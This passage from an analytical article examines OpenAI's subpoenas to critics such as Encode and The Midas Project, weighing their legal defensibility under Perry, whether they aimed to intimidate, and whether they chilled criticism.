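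Encode would still have had to show that disclosure was likely to frighten donors away. It could have pointed to its supporters at AI companies, who might fear for their jobs or future careers. OpenAI could have offered to let only its outside lawyers see the names, but the Ninth Circuit found a similar restriction insufficient in *Perry*. A judge would probably have denied the request for the full list or limited it to donors with some connection to Musk.

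The request for all documents about SB 53 was the least defensible. Musk was suing over OpenAI's charitable mission, and a bill about safety frameworks had almost nothing to do with that. OpenAI could have justified the part of the request that asked whether Musk had coordinated with Encode on the bill, but a judge would probably have struck out the rest as irrelevant without needing to consider the privilege. If it had come up, *Perry* would have protected Encode's internal strategy more clearly than its messages to legislators.

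These are only predictions. Disputes with groups in other states might also have gone to judges outside the Ninth Circuit, who did not have to follow *Perry*.

### Did OpenAI mean to intimidate its critics?

OpenAI seems to have sincerely suspected that rivals were funding its critics. O'Leary had raised the subject with the coalition months before the known subpoenas. On a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that competitors were funding them and asked them to "reveal themselves", according to Gizmodo. If OpenAI had invented this suspicion as a pretext, it would have had less reason to pursue it through letters, calls and a complaint to a regulator.

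But sincere suspicion does not explain why OpenAI asked for everything on SB 53 and its own governance. Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who always used aggressive tactics and then failed to supervise them, though he didn't think this excused the company. Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI could have limited the damage by admitting that its lawyers had gone too far. Kwon instead defended the subpoenas twice, so the company took responsibility for them even if its executives had not chosen the wording.

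Some critics blamed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, for the subpoenas because of his reputation as a ruthless political operative. That reputation is not evidence that he chose the recipients or wrote the requests. Emails between OpenAI and its lawyers might show who did, but these are usually privileged.

OpenAI's failure to enforce the subpoenas could support either side. It could have gone to court for the information, as it did with Meta. It may have held back because it only wanted to frighten or exhaust its critics, and sending the subpoenas was enough for that, or because its lawyers decided that the documents were not worth a court fight. OpenAI most likely had a real question about Musk and let its lawyers ask for far more than they needed to answer it. There is not enough evidence to say that anyone at the company did this to silence critics.

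### Did the subpoenas silence anyone?

The subpoenas could discourage criticism even if OpenAI never intended that. Page called them "an effective tax on criticism", because a group that expects to need lawyers may decide not to speak. Free lawyers, like those Encode found, reduce the cost but not the stress or lost time. The Midas Project also had trouble getting insurance.

The best-known recipients kept criticizing OpenAI. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to give his full account, but he told Goldman he did so because he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill. In the summer of 2026 he was still accusing OpenAI of weakening AI laws. He told POLITICO (2026) that the company had weakened New York's law, largely by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to bring it closer to California's.

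Other recipients also continued their work. The Midas Project twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped check the company's compliance with the restructuring conditions, and the San Francisco Foundation's coalition wrote to Bonta again in May 2026, according to the Economic Security Project.

The publicity may even have helped some of them. Encode went from three full-time employees in October 2025 to ten listed staff by August 2026, though growing public interest in AI could also explain this. Calvin's posts spread widely and drew support from people who did not usually side with AI safety groups.

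But groups that kept talking are the easiest to observe. Johnston said OpenAI's approach might have worked if he had been "a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated". A less experienced campaigner may have seen what happened to him and chosen another target. A donor who stopped giving, or an OpenAI employee who decided not to contact Encode, would have little reason to say so publicly. Encode and The Midas Project could provide better evidence by reporting, without naming anyone, whether donations and approaches from insiders fell after August 2025.
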